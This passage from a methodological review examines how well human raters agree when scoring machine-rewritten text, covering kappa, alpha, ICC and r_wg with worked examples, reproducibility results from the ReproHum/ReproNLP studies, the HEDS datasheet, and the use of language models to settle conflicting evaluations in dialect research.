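| German, plausibility | 10 | 60% | 80% | 0.405 |
| Vietnamese, meaning | 10 | 60% | 90% | 0.583 |
| Vietnamese, style | 13 | 38.5% | 84.6% | 0.493 |
| Vietnamese, plausibility | 12 | 50% | 75% | 0.545 |

The German raters gave the same meaning score to six texts out of ten and were within one point on nine, but their kappa is close to zero. The Vietnamese raters had the same percentages and a kappa of 0.583. An invented set of scores that fits the German percentages, kappa and published mean of 4.60 shows how this can happen, though the real scores may have been different.

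| | Texts 1 to 6 | Text 7 | Text 8 | Text 9 | Text 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater B | 5 each | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Squared difference | 0 each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so Dₒ is 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2. To find Dₑ, we compare each of A's ten scores with each of B's ten. The squared differences for these 100 pairs add up to 130, so Dₑ is 130 ÷ 100 = 1.3. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1.2 ÷ 1.3 = 0.077.

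Three quarters of the observed disagreement comes from text 10. If B had given it a 5 instead of a 2, Dₒ would be 0.3, Dₑ would be 0.58 and kappa would be 0.48. A single rating, possibly a misclick, can therefore change the apparent agreement on ten texts from almost none to moderate. The German figure of 0.58 for authorship is just as fragile, with a rough 95 per cent interval from about 0.1 to 1. Doan and colleagues call all these figures exploratory for this reason. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends always reporting such an interval.

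The other cause is that nearly all the scores are at the top of the scale. When most scores are 5, shuffling them hardly increases the disagreement, so even a small observed disagreement is about as large as chance would produce. If the Vietnamese raters' disagreements were as large as those in the example, their Dₑ must have been about 2.9, which means they used much more of the scale.

The German kappa is therefore poor evidence that the raters were careless. When nearly every rewriting keeps the meaning, raters have few chances to show that they can tell good ones from bad. A better test would include some rewritings with deliberate errors. Researchers would need to report agreement on these separately, because adding obvious failures can raise kappa even if raters agree no more on the difficult texts.

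### Krippendorff's alpha and intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa needs two raters who have both judged every text. Many studies have more raters or gaps in the data, for instance because nobody may rate a text they rewrote. Krippendorff's alpha (α) can handle both. Its formula looks the same as that of weighted kappa:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Kappa and alpha differ in how they calculate chance agreement. Kappa uses each rater's own mix of scores, while alpha pools everyone's scores and draws pairs from the pool, as if the raters were interchangeable. In the invented example, the pool contains fifteen 5s, three 4s, one 3 and one 2. The average squared difference between two scores drawn from it is 1.35, so alpha is 1 − 1.2 ÷ 1.35 = 0.11. The two measures are not quite equivalent even for two raters and unordered categories, although James describes them that way. If every mismatch in the example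 counts equally, kappa is 0.09 and alpha is 0.07.

Researchers also have to choose how alpha measures the distance between scores. The calculation above treats the scores as interval data, with equal steps between them. The ordinal version measures the distance between two scores by how many of the pooled scores lie between them. For the same example, it gives an alpha of 0.23, twice the interval figure.

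The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates the share of the variation in scores due to differences between the texts. This makes it the closest of these measures to the definition of reliability. It has several versions, which can give different values for the same scores. Suppose one rater gives three texts 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter rater gives them 2, 3 and 4. They never agree exactly, and their unweighted kappa is −0.29. The ICC for consistency, which ignores a constant difference in severity, is a perfect 1. The ICC for absolute agreement, which counts that difference as error, is 0.67.

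The appropriate version depends on how the study assigns texts to raters. Consistency is enough if the same raters judge every system's version of a text, since differences in severity then cancel out. Otherwise, absolute agreement matters. James also distinguishes the ICC of a single rating from the ICC of the average of several raters. The ICC of the average is higher whenever the single-rating ICC is between 0 and 1, so readers can't fully interpret "an ICC of 0.8" unless the paper specifies which one it is.

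### Single texts and averages

Averages can be reliable even if single ratings are not. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters when a single rating has reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When a single rating has a reliability of 0.22, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of three raters' ratings a reliability of 0.66 ÷ 1.44 = 0.46. Fourteen raters fall just short of 0.8, so reaching it takes fifteen. The formula assumes that the raters are equally good and that their errors are unrelated. If they all mistake the same slang for an error, adding more such raters won't help.

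Fifteen ratings per text would be very expensive for a study of AAL. But most studies are meant to compare systems, and a system's mean rating covers many texts. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Julius Steen and Katja Markert measured how much difference this makes. Sixty people rated the coherence of summaries of 100 news articles on a seven-point scale. Each article had one reference summary and four summaries by different programs, and three people rated each summary. Agreement was low, with an ordinal alpha of 0.22.

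Steen and Markert then split the ratings at random into two halves that shared neither raters nor articles, like two small independent studies. They calculated each of the five sources' mean score in each half and correlated the two sets of means. Over 1,000 random splits, the average correlation, called split-half reliability, was 0.96. The raters often disagreed about a particular summary, but their mean scores were consistent about which programs wrote coherently.

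*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* found a similar contrast when people marked errors in generated text. In that 2026 study, alpha was 0.37 for individual tokens but 0.81 for incorrect facts at the level of whole systems.

The 0.96 correlation depends on how different the systems were. Their mean coherence scores ranged widely, from 3.52 to 5.25. If they had been a quarter as far apart, with the same amount of error, the expected correlation would have been about 0.6. Even in the real data, the reference summaries (4.33) and one of the programs (4.17) did not differ significantly. Many of the gaps between people and models in Deas and colleagues' study are small too, so a high split-half correlation from another study doesn't show that those gaps are reliable.

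Averaging over texts also doesn't remove a rater's dislike of one system's style, which is a serious problem when there are few raters. Steen and Markert simulated studies with 100 articles and three ratings per summary, in which all the systems were equally good. When the same three people did all the rating, ordinary significance tests found a significant difference in about 40 per cent of the trials instead of the intended 5 per cent. In their survey of summarisation research, 58 of the 95 rating studies didn't state how many raters took part.

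### Why different indices cannot be compared

The invented German scores show how much depends on the choice of index. All the figures below come from the same twenty ratings.

| Index | Value | What the index compares the ratings with |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within one point | 90% | Nothing |
| Exact agreement | 60% | Nothing |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | 0.09 | Each rater's own scores, shuffled |
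| Weighted kappa, squared differences | 0.08 | Each rater's own scores, shuffled |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.11 | All scores in one pool |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.23 | All scores in one pool, with distances based on rank |
| ICC, single rating, absolute agreement | 0.08 | The total variation in the scores |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.55 | A formula that expects little chance agreement when scores are bunched |
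| r_wg | 0.93 | The greatest disagreement the scale allows |

The last index, r_wg, measures how far the ratings are from complete disagreement. On a five-point scale, complete disagreement means that one rater gives a 1 and the other a 5, a squared difference of 16. The example has an average squared difference of 1.2, so r_wg is 1 − 1.2 ÷ 16 = 0.93. If we shuffled both raters' scores at random, the average would be 1.3 and r_wg would still be 0.92. The index can show that raters rarely gave wildly different scores, but it can't show that they were distinguishing between the texts, because it barely changes when the scores have nothing to do with the texts.

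Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, report an average r_wg of 0.84 for 8,617 texts, each scored by two raters for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. The texts came from five tasks, including translation (r_wg 0.87) and paraphrasing (r_wg 0.73). Alam and colleagues conclude that the ratings are reliable. But the average score was 4.33 out of 5, so many ratings must have been near the top of the scale, where r_wg is high almost automatically. Agreement may have been lower for paraphrasing because paraphrases are harder to judge, as they suggest, but the average score was also lower, at 3.84, which left the raters more room to differ.

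*I Understand How You Feel* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures. Three bilingual raters judged machine translations between English and Japanese, and their agreement was 0.26 on whether the emotion and tone survived and 0.39 on accuracy. The paper doesn't name the index it used. If it was a kappa or an alpha, these raters may have agreed as well as those with an r_wg of 0.84, or better.

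Comparing the two questions within Pang and colleagues' study is safer, since the raters and presumably the index were the same. The average scores were also nearly equal, at 5.61 out of 7 for emotion and 5.65 for accuracy. Without margins of error, the lower agreement on emotion is only weak evidence that people agree less about tone than about meaning. Raters also agreed less about fluency (0.32) than about accuracy, so lower agreement isn't unique to tone.

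Even a single study may use different agreement indices for different questions. For Hindi texts, *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of 0.54 on whether a person or a model wrote them, and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.776 on factual accuracy. Raters may well find facts easier to judge than authorship, but part of the difference could come from the change of index.

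Verbal labels for agreement scores add to the confusion. On Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, a kappa of 0.54 is "moderate". On Krippendorff's 1980 scale, researchers should discard anything below 0.67 and treat results between 0.67 and 0.8 as tentative. Both sets of boundaries are conventions. Krippendorff introduced the 0.67 cutoff cautiously and later regarded 0.8 as the minimum for serious purposes. Publishing every individual rating avoids most of these problems, because readers can then calculate whichever index they need.

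### Is low agreement a fault?

Most of the agreement figures that Amidei and colleagues surveyed fall below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.67. They think the threshold is wrong for ratings of generated text, because people differ in how they understand and value language. If it is right, researchers should discard most of these ratings.

Amidei and colleagues base this partly on their own attempt to write better guidelines, which they describe in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018). Four people, two of whom wrote the paper, rated questions about short passages. After each round, the team discussed the results and rewrote the criteria, but some disagreement always remained. They also point to an earlier experiment in which two experts analysed English grammar with a 449-page manual and still reached different answers. Amidei and colleagues warn that if researchers force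 raters to agree, developers may build systems that write less like people. In dialect rating, a strict list of approved features would have that effect.

Others have shown that better methods can raise agreement. *RankME* (2018) argues that research has too readily blamed inconsistent ratings on personal preference. Its raters scored texts relative to one another on a continuous scale, and their ratings were significantly more consistent than with traditional methods. Amidei and colleagues themselves cite a project in which three raters discussed the criteria between rounds and eventually reached agreement of 0.94 on one criterion. In another, agreement on the senses of nouns rose from 0.46 to 0.86 when researchers merged senses, reducing the average per noun from 7.6 to 4.

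Neither side's evidence settles whether disagreement between raters is legitimate or an error. Disagreement that survives a few rounds of revision could still come from raters' mistakes. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the earlier disagreement was error either. Raters who talk to each other may settle on a convention that another group wouldn't share, and merging categories removes disagreements by giving up distinctions.

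Some agreement figures are low because some raters score more strictly than others, not because they are careless or read the text differently. Amidei and colleagues reanalysed 5,822 image captions that three experts had scored from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, low enough to discard the data by Krippendorff's scale. But when the experts disagreed, the third consistently scored higher than the second, and the second higher than the first. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which measures whether raters put texts in the same order, was 0.98.

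Amidei and colleagues therefore want studies to report a correlation as well as an agreement index. This is good advice, but gamma makes raters look more consistent than they are. It ignores every pair of texts that either rater scored equally, and ties are common on a four-point scale. In their pilot, three native speakers had a perfect gamma for fluency and a kappa below 0.4, but they gave only yes-or-no answers on ten questions. With so few answers, a perfect gamma requires little more than the stricter raters approving only questions that the more generous ones also approve.

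### Telling error from real differences

Low agreement can come from careless raters, from a vague question, or from people who understand the question but read the text differently. *We need to consider disagreement in evaluation* divides the sources of disagreement into the annotator, the data and the context. Researchers can't identify the source from an agreement index alone, so they need other evidence.

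The most direct check on carelessness is to have the same people rate some texts again after a delay. The table shows two invented groups of raters. In both, the correlation between two raters' scores is 0.22. The total variance of the scores is 1.0, and the first three rows divide it by source.

| | Careless raters | Raters who read differently |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between texts that all raters notice | 0.22 | 0.22 |
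| A rater's own lasting reactions to particular texts | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Error that changes from one session to the next | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Correlation between two raters | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Correlation between one rater's two sessions | 0.30 | 0.80 |

When the careless raters score the same text again, their scores differ from their own earlier ones nearly as much as from each other's. The other raters mostly repeat their own scores, so their disagreements reflect lasting differences between them. The Spearman-Brown formula treats the two groups identically, and fifteen raters would give a reliable average in either case. But for the second group, the average may describe a reading that few people share. If half of the raters find a passage affectionate and half find it mocking, a mean of 3 for tone preservation doesn't show that split, which is the most useful result.

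If the delay before re-rating is short, raters may remember their earlier answers and seem more consistent than they are. Raters can also repeat the same misunderstanding. Someone who takes "tone" to mean politeness because the question is unclear will give similar scores a month later.

Researchers can test whether the question is vague by giving a clearer version to a random half of the raters. In Deas and colleagues' study, the clearer version could have told raters to count lost profanity as a change of tone. Higher agreement on tone among those raters would have meant that the original wording probably caused some of the disagreement. A clearer question would not settle the ambiguity of *juvi*, because two AAL speakers could understand the question perfectly and still disagree about the word.

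In Pang and colleagues' study, agreement varied considerably with the question. Three native speakers of each language judged whether a reply acknowledged that someone's feelings made sense, and their average kappa was 0.75. When three native speakers judged whether such a reply should come next in a conversation, kappa was 0.45. The second question leaves more room for personal views because it is about what would be appropriate rather than what a text does. Raters probably have the same difficulty agreeing on whether a chatbot should use a dialect at all.

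Researchers can also learn from which texts people disagree on. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders who had labelled the same texts. In the studies where the coders were fairly reliable, the models' average agreement with a third person was about 0.89 on texts where two other people agreed, but 0.66 where those two disagreed. Random slips would not have predicted where the models and the third person would differ, so something in the texts or the labelling instructions was ambiguous. Researchers would still have to read the texts to find out which.

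Disagreement can depend on the raters as well as the texts. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), individual annotators had lasting tendencies, and certain pairs consistently agreed or disagreed. These patterns are hard to explain by inattention. For AAL, researchers could check whether they match the raters' region or age. If speakers from Atlanta accept a phrase and speakers from Washington reject it, separate means for the two groups are more informative than one mean with a low alpha.

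Asking raters for their reasons can identify mistakes more directly. A rater who no longer accepts their own reason for a label, as sometimes happened in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, probably made a mistake. If two raters still stand by opposite scores and can point to the words they based them on, the text probably has more than one reasonable reading.

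## Whether a repeated study gives the same result

Raters in one study can agree closely even when another laboratory would get different scores. They read the same instructions, use the same interface and often come from the same pool of people, all of which can push their scores in the same direction. For example, two teams could both report excellent agreement but very different meaning scores for GPT-4 if only one told its raters to count lost profanity as lost meaning.

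A laboratory can't estimate from its own ratings how much results vary between laboratories. Suppose the gap between GPT-4 and people varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, because they recruit and instruct raters differently, and chance adds a standard deviation of 0.1 within each laboratory. A team that knew only about the 0.1 would expect a second team's gap to differ from its own by about √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14 points, but the typical difference would be √(2 × (0.3² + 0.1²)) = 0.45 points. More raters would reduce the chance variation within each laboratory but not the variation between laboratories.

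Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, borrows two terms from metrology, the science of measurement, to describe how closely repeated results agree. Repeatability is how close the results are when the same people measure the same thing again under the same conditions within a short time. Reproducibility is how close they are when the place, the people or other conditions change.

### The ReproHum project and its measures

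Belz, Thomson and colleagues, in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, point out that researchers almost never test whether human evaluations of language systems are reproducible. Their project ReproHum set out to test this by having partner laboratories repeat published studies, normally two laboratories for each study. Each laboratory repeats one rating question on one set of texts, and may not contact the original team or the other laboratory. The project presents its results at ReproNLP, an annual exercise also open to other researchers. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) give the latest overview in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, and expect the 2025 exercise to be the last.

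ReproHum mainly uses three measures. The coefficient of variation shows how much a system's score changed between studies, relative to its average:

coefficient of variation = 100 × (1 + 1 ÷ 4n) × s ÷ m

Here n is the number of studies, m is the mean of their scores, and s is the standard deviation with a correction for small samples. Scores are first shifted so that the scale starts at 0. For two studies, the formula gives almost exactly 100 times the difference between the scores divided by their mean. If a system scores 4.71 on a five-point scale and 3.85 when the study is repeated, the shifted scores are 3.71 and 2.85, and the coefficient is 100 × 0.86 ÷ 3.28, or about 26.

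Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10 good, from 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. These bands reflect what past repetitions achieved, so a value in the good band may still be too high for a particular question. For example, a score can fall from 4.0 to 3.7 and stay at the edge of the good band, but 0.3 points is also the gap between GPT-4 and people on human-likeness in Deas and colleagues' mainstream texts.

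The coefficient also depends on where a score lies on the scale. A drop from 4.5 to 4.0 gives a coefficient of about 15, while an equal drop from 2.0 to 1.5 gives about 66. Even so, its use has spread beyond language research. *RecourseBench* (2026) uses it to compare repeated tests of algorithms that suggest how people could change an automated decision about them.

The other two measures compare systems with each other. One is the correlation between the systems' scores in the two studies, and the other is the share of pairs of systems that both studies put in the same order (pairwise rankings upheld). Both measures need several systems to be informative. With only three, a repetition that ranked them at random would match the original order on all three pairs one time in six.

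### A meaning study that did not repeat

The repeated study closest to dialect rewriting is by Reif and colleagues (2022), who had systems rewrite sentences in other styles. *ReproHum #0669-08* (Onderková, Lango and colleagues, 2025) repeated the ratings of meaning preservation for 50 sentences that the systems were asked to make more positive. Raters used a slider from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores from the ReproNLP overview.

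| System | Original | Repetition | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told only to paraphrase | 90.3 | 45.8 | 65 |
| Translation into another language and back | 86.8 | 73.3 | 17 |
| Language model shown examples of other styles | 86.5 | 65.1 | 28 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.3 | 68.2 | 22 |
| People | 85.3 | 74.8 | 13 |
| Language model without examples | 69.7 | 49.4 | 34 |

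The system with the highest score in the original study came last in the repetition, and only 6 of the 15 pairwise rankings stayed the same. Reif and colleagues had concluded that their method, the model with examples, was comparable to human writers, but in the repetition it scored nearly ten points below them. The average coefficient is 29.9, which still counts as medium, so the average does not show the most important change.

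The rankings make the two studies look more different than they are. Of the nine pairs of systems whose order was not reproduced, five include the paraphrasing system. The systems in the other four pairs were at most 1.5 points apart in the original study, and one of those pairs was tied. Onderková and colleagues also had to read the original scores off a bar chart. Without the paraphrasing system, the correlation between the two studies rises from 0.32 to 0.91, although the higher figure depends heavily on one system that scored badly in both.

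Reif and colleagues used six professional annotators, who first rated ten practice examples and could ask questions about the instructions. Onderková and colleagues, who repeated the study, had to use six online workers and couldn't hold such a practice session. Agreement among these workers was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10, but the original study didn't report agreement. Onderková and colleagues suspect that the missing session mattered, because judging whether a text keeps its meaning is counterintuitive when it was rewritten to change its sentiment. They also suggest that people may expect more from AI than they did in 2021.

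Either explanation could account for the general fall in scores, but neither easily explains the paraphrasing system's result. Untrained raters might well count added cheerfulness as a change of meaning, but that should have lowered the other systems' scores more, because the paraphrasing system was not asked to add any. Perhaps the workers marked it down for failing to make the sentences more positive. One of the datasets may also contain an error.

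### A meaning study that repeated almost exactly

Hosking and Lapata's 2021 study of systems that reword questions had the opposite outcome. Raters saw two rewordings and chose the one closer in meaning to the original question. A system gained a point for each win and lost one for each defeat, for a score from −100 to 100. Two teams repeated the study, Steen and Markert (2025) in *ReproHum #0744-02* and a group at the University of Illinois Chicago.

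| System | Original | Steen and Markert | Chicago | Outputs identical to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 58 | 57 | 57 | 46% |
| Separator | −6 | −3 | 1 | 7% |
| Latent BoW | −12 | −9 | −13 | 12% |
| DiPS | −39 | −46 | −45 | 2% |

All six pairwise rankings were the same both times, and the average coefficient of variation was 4.1. The raters were different here too. Steen and Markert recruited through a different platform, and 79 per cent of their raters lived in the United Kingdom. They also asked only about meaning instead of three qualities at once.

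The last column shows why the result was so stable. VAE returned nearly half of the questions unchanged, which preserved their meaning. DiPS often replaced words it didn't know with a placeholder, which removed information. Steen and Markert wrote simple rules that choose the copy if there is only one, otherwise avoid the placeholder, and pick at random when neither rule settles the choice. These rules gave scores close to those of the human raters, with only the two middle systems swapped.

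The study is therefore good evidence that people in different places recognise copying and missing words, but much weaker evidence that they would agree about subtler changes. If Deas and colleagues' study were repeated, Flan-T5 would probably get high meaning scores again because it copied so much. GPT-4's score of 3.96 in mainstream English is less likely to be repeated, since it depends partly on how raters treat missing profanity.

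Even the order of the two middle systems is uncertain. Hosking and Lapata claimed that Separator, their own system, preserved meaning better than Latent BoW. Separator was ahead in all three studies, but Steen and Markert found that its lead was not statistically significant when they repeated the study.

### Scores can fall while rankings hold

A repeated study can reproduce the order of the systems but not their scores. In one study in the 2025 overview, five people rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. In the repetition, scores fell from 4.95 to 4.38 for the human-written texts, from 4.71 to 3.85 for the new system and from 4.08 to 3.14 for an older system. The average coefficient of variation was 26, but the order of the three stayed the same.

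Belz and Thomson (2024) report a similar result for fluency in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. In the original study, two people rated definitions of scientific terms from 1 to 4. Two laboratories then repeated the study with two raters each.

| System | Original | Tilburg | Groningen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.02 |
| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.57 | 2.40 |
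| DExperts | 2.33 | 2.28 | 1.81 |

All three studies ranked the systems in the same order, but the gaps between them varied. GeDi's lead over DExperts was 0.87 points in the original study, 0.59 in Groningen and 0.29 in Tilburg. A single study is therefore a more reliable guide to which system scored higher than to the size of its lead. The same caution applies to GPT-4's 0.57-point deficit on meaning in Deas and colleagues' study.

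A different question about definitions from the same systems gave much less consistent results. Two people in the original study and two in Bucharest checked whether the definitions contained factual errors. Counting only errors that both raters found, SVM had errors in 16 per cent of its definitions in the original study and 57 per cent in the repetition, and only one of the three rankings stayed the same. The coefficient for SVM is 112. The same ratings would have given a coefficient of about 64 if the teams had reported the share of definitions without errors, which is another reason not to rely on this measure alone.

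The lowest average coefficient so far for any human evaluation at ReproNLP is 1.1. In that study, seven people read four summaries at a time and marked the most and least informative. The four systems' scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by at most 0.02, and all six rankings stayed the same.

Across the editions from 2023 to 2025, questions that compared texts had an average coefficient of 16, while direct ratings averaged 23. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring method, since stricter raters can't lower every score in a comparison. The coefficient can be low even when the ratings contain no information. If raters had chosen at random in two studies as large as Hosking and Lapata's, every system would have scored close to 0 both times, and the average coefficient would have been about 3. The rankings are better evidence that their study repeated well, because four systems would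 keep the same order by chance in only one repetition out of 24.

Belz and colleagues also found that studies with more raters tended to give more similar results when repeated. With one exception, every study with seven or more raters had a coefficient below 23. Seven of the eight studies with a coefficient under 11 offered raters three or fewer possible answers. These patterns come from only 26 sets of studies, and many of those with large groups of raters also asked for simple comparisons, so the causes are hard to separate. One study with only three raters and a three-point scale still had coefficients between 3 and 10 on its three questions. But Deas and colleagues' design, with four raters giving direct ratings on a five-point scale, has none of the features that went with better results.

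### Missing information and the HEDS datasheet

*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) examined 116 papers with human evaluations that seemed affordable to repeat. Fewer than 5 per cent gave enough public information for other researchers to repeat the evaluation. The number of raters was unclear in 59 papers, and the type of rater in 37.

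The team then wrote to the researchers behind all 116 papers, and 39 per cent replied. Many couldn't help, most often because they had left the university where they did the work and hadn't kept the files. Only 13 per cent of the papers had enough information. The team selected six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five of them, some serious enough to make the conclusions unsafe. It therefore decided to correct and standardise each study and have two laboratories run the new version, instead of comparing a repetition with the original as planned.

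*A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer* (2021) covers 97 papers and finds that researchers who study rewriting also often describe their rating procedures too vaguely for others to reproduce them. Deas and colleagues describe their procedure better than most, but they do not make clear how many people rated each text.

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a standard form meant to prevent such gaps. Researchers use it to record, among other things:

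- how many texts and raters there were
- what expertise and training the raters had, and whether any of them were authors of the study
- the exact wording of the question and the possible answers
- the platform that collected the answers and the checks on their quality.

Belz uses 18 of its questions, along with four other details such as the test data, to judge how similar two studies are. If all of these match and the results still differ, there may be a problem with reproducibility. Belz acknowledges that there is not yet an objective basis for choosing exactly these properties.

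A form also can't record everything about a study. It can record that Reif and colleagues trained their annotators, but not everything the annotators learned by asking questions. Even the successful repetition of Hosking and Lapata's study relied on the original interface and groupings of texts, which Hosking and Lapata supplied only on request. Researchers should publish such materials with the form. For a dialect study, they should also record which variety each rater speaks and where the rater learned it.

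### Language models as arbiters

Two repetitions of the same study can contradict each other. In one study, three people ranked explanations of fact-checks by how well they covered the important points. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated it and upheld all three rankings, with the human-written explanations in first place. A repetition at Peking University put the human-written explanations last and upheld only one ranking. Loakman and Lin upheld the rankings even though agreement among the raters was low, with an alpha of 0.26 in the original and 0.35 in their repetition.

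*Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) proposes using language models to decide which result to trust when repetitions of a study contradict each other. Huidrom and Belz took three such studies and gave the human raters' instructions to twelve groups of models. The models' scores generally correlated strongly with the original study and one repetition, but not with the other. Huidrom and Belz conclude that results matching the models' scores are more likely to be right. A related paper, *Ask Me Like I'm Human* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025), reports that models given such instructions can match human evaluations better than human judges do.

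Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they learn from similar text and may share biases. Huidrom and Belz accept that this agreement may be unsurprising. The groups of models also overlapped. For a study in which people rated meeting summaries, nine groups of four came from the same six models, so any two groups shared at least two models.

The high correlations in that study also depend mostly on the gap between the human summaries and the rest. The models' scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the original ratings of seven sources of summaries, one of which was human writers. Without the human summaries, which scored far above the others, the correlations fall to between 0.21 and 0.57. The models' scores are therefore good evidence that people wrote the best summaries, but little evidence of which system was better than another. They still count against the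 repetition that disagreed, which scored the human summaries below two of the systems. Its scores had almost no correlation with any others, and Huidrom and Belz suspect that a coding error separated the scores from their texts. Checking the raw data would test this more directly than collecting scores from more models.

ReproNLP first used the method in 2025. For factual errors in scientific definitions, the models produced the same ranking as the original study. For Reif and colleagues' study, the models' results did not clearly favour either the original or the repetition. They placed the paraphrasing system second, close to its original position, but placed the human texts first, as in the repetition. They matched 10 of the 15 original rankings and 9 of those from the repetition.

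Shared bias is a particular danger in dialect research. If AAL speakers found a passage mocking and raters with little knowledge of AAL found it authentic, models that had learned mostly from other people's imitations of AAL might all rate it authentic too. Painter and colleagues' results show that this kind of error is possible, since a model judge without a feature list missed the Northern British dialect that native speakers clearly heard. A third group of speakers, recruited separately, would settle the disagreement better than models would. Models could still help find the texts on which the two studies differ most, so that speakers can examine those first.
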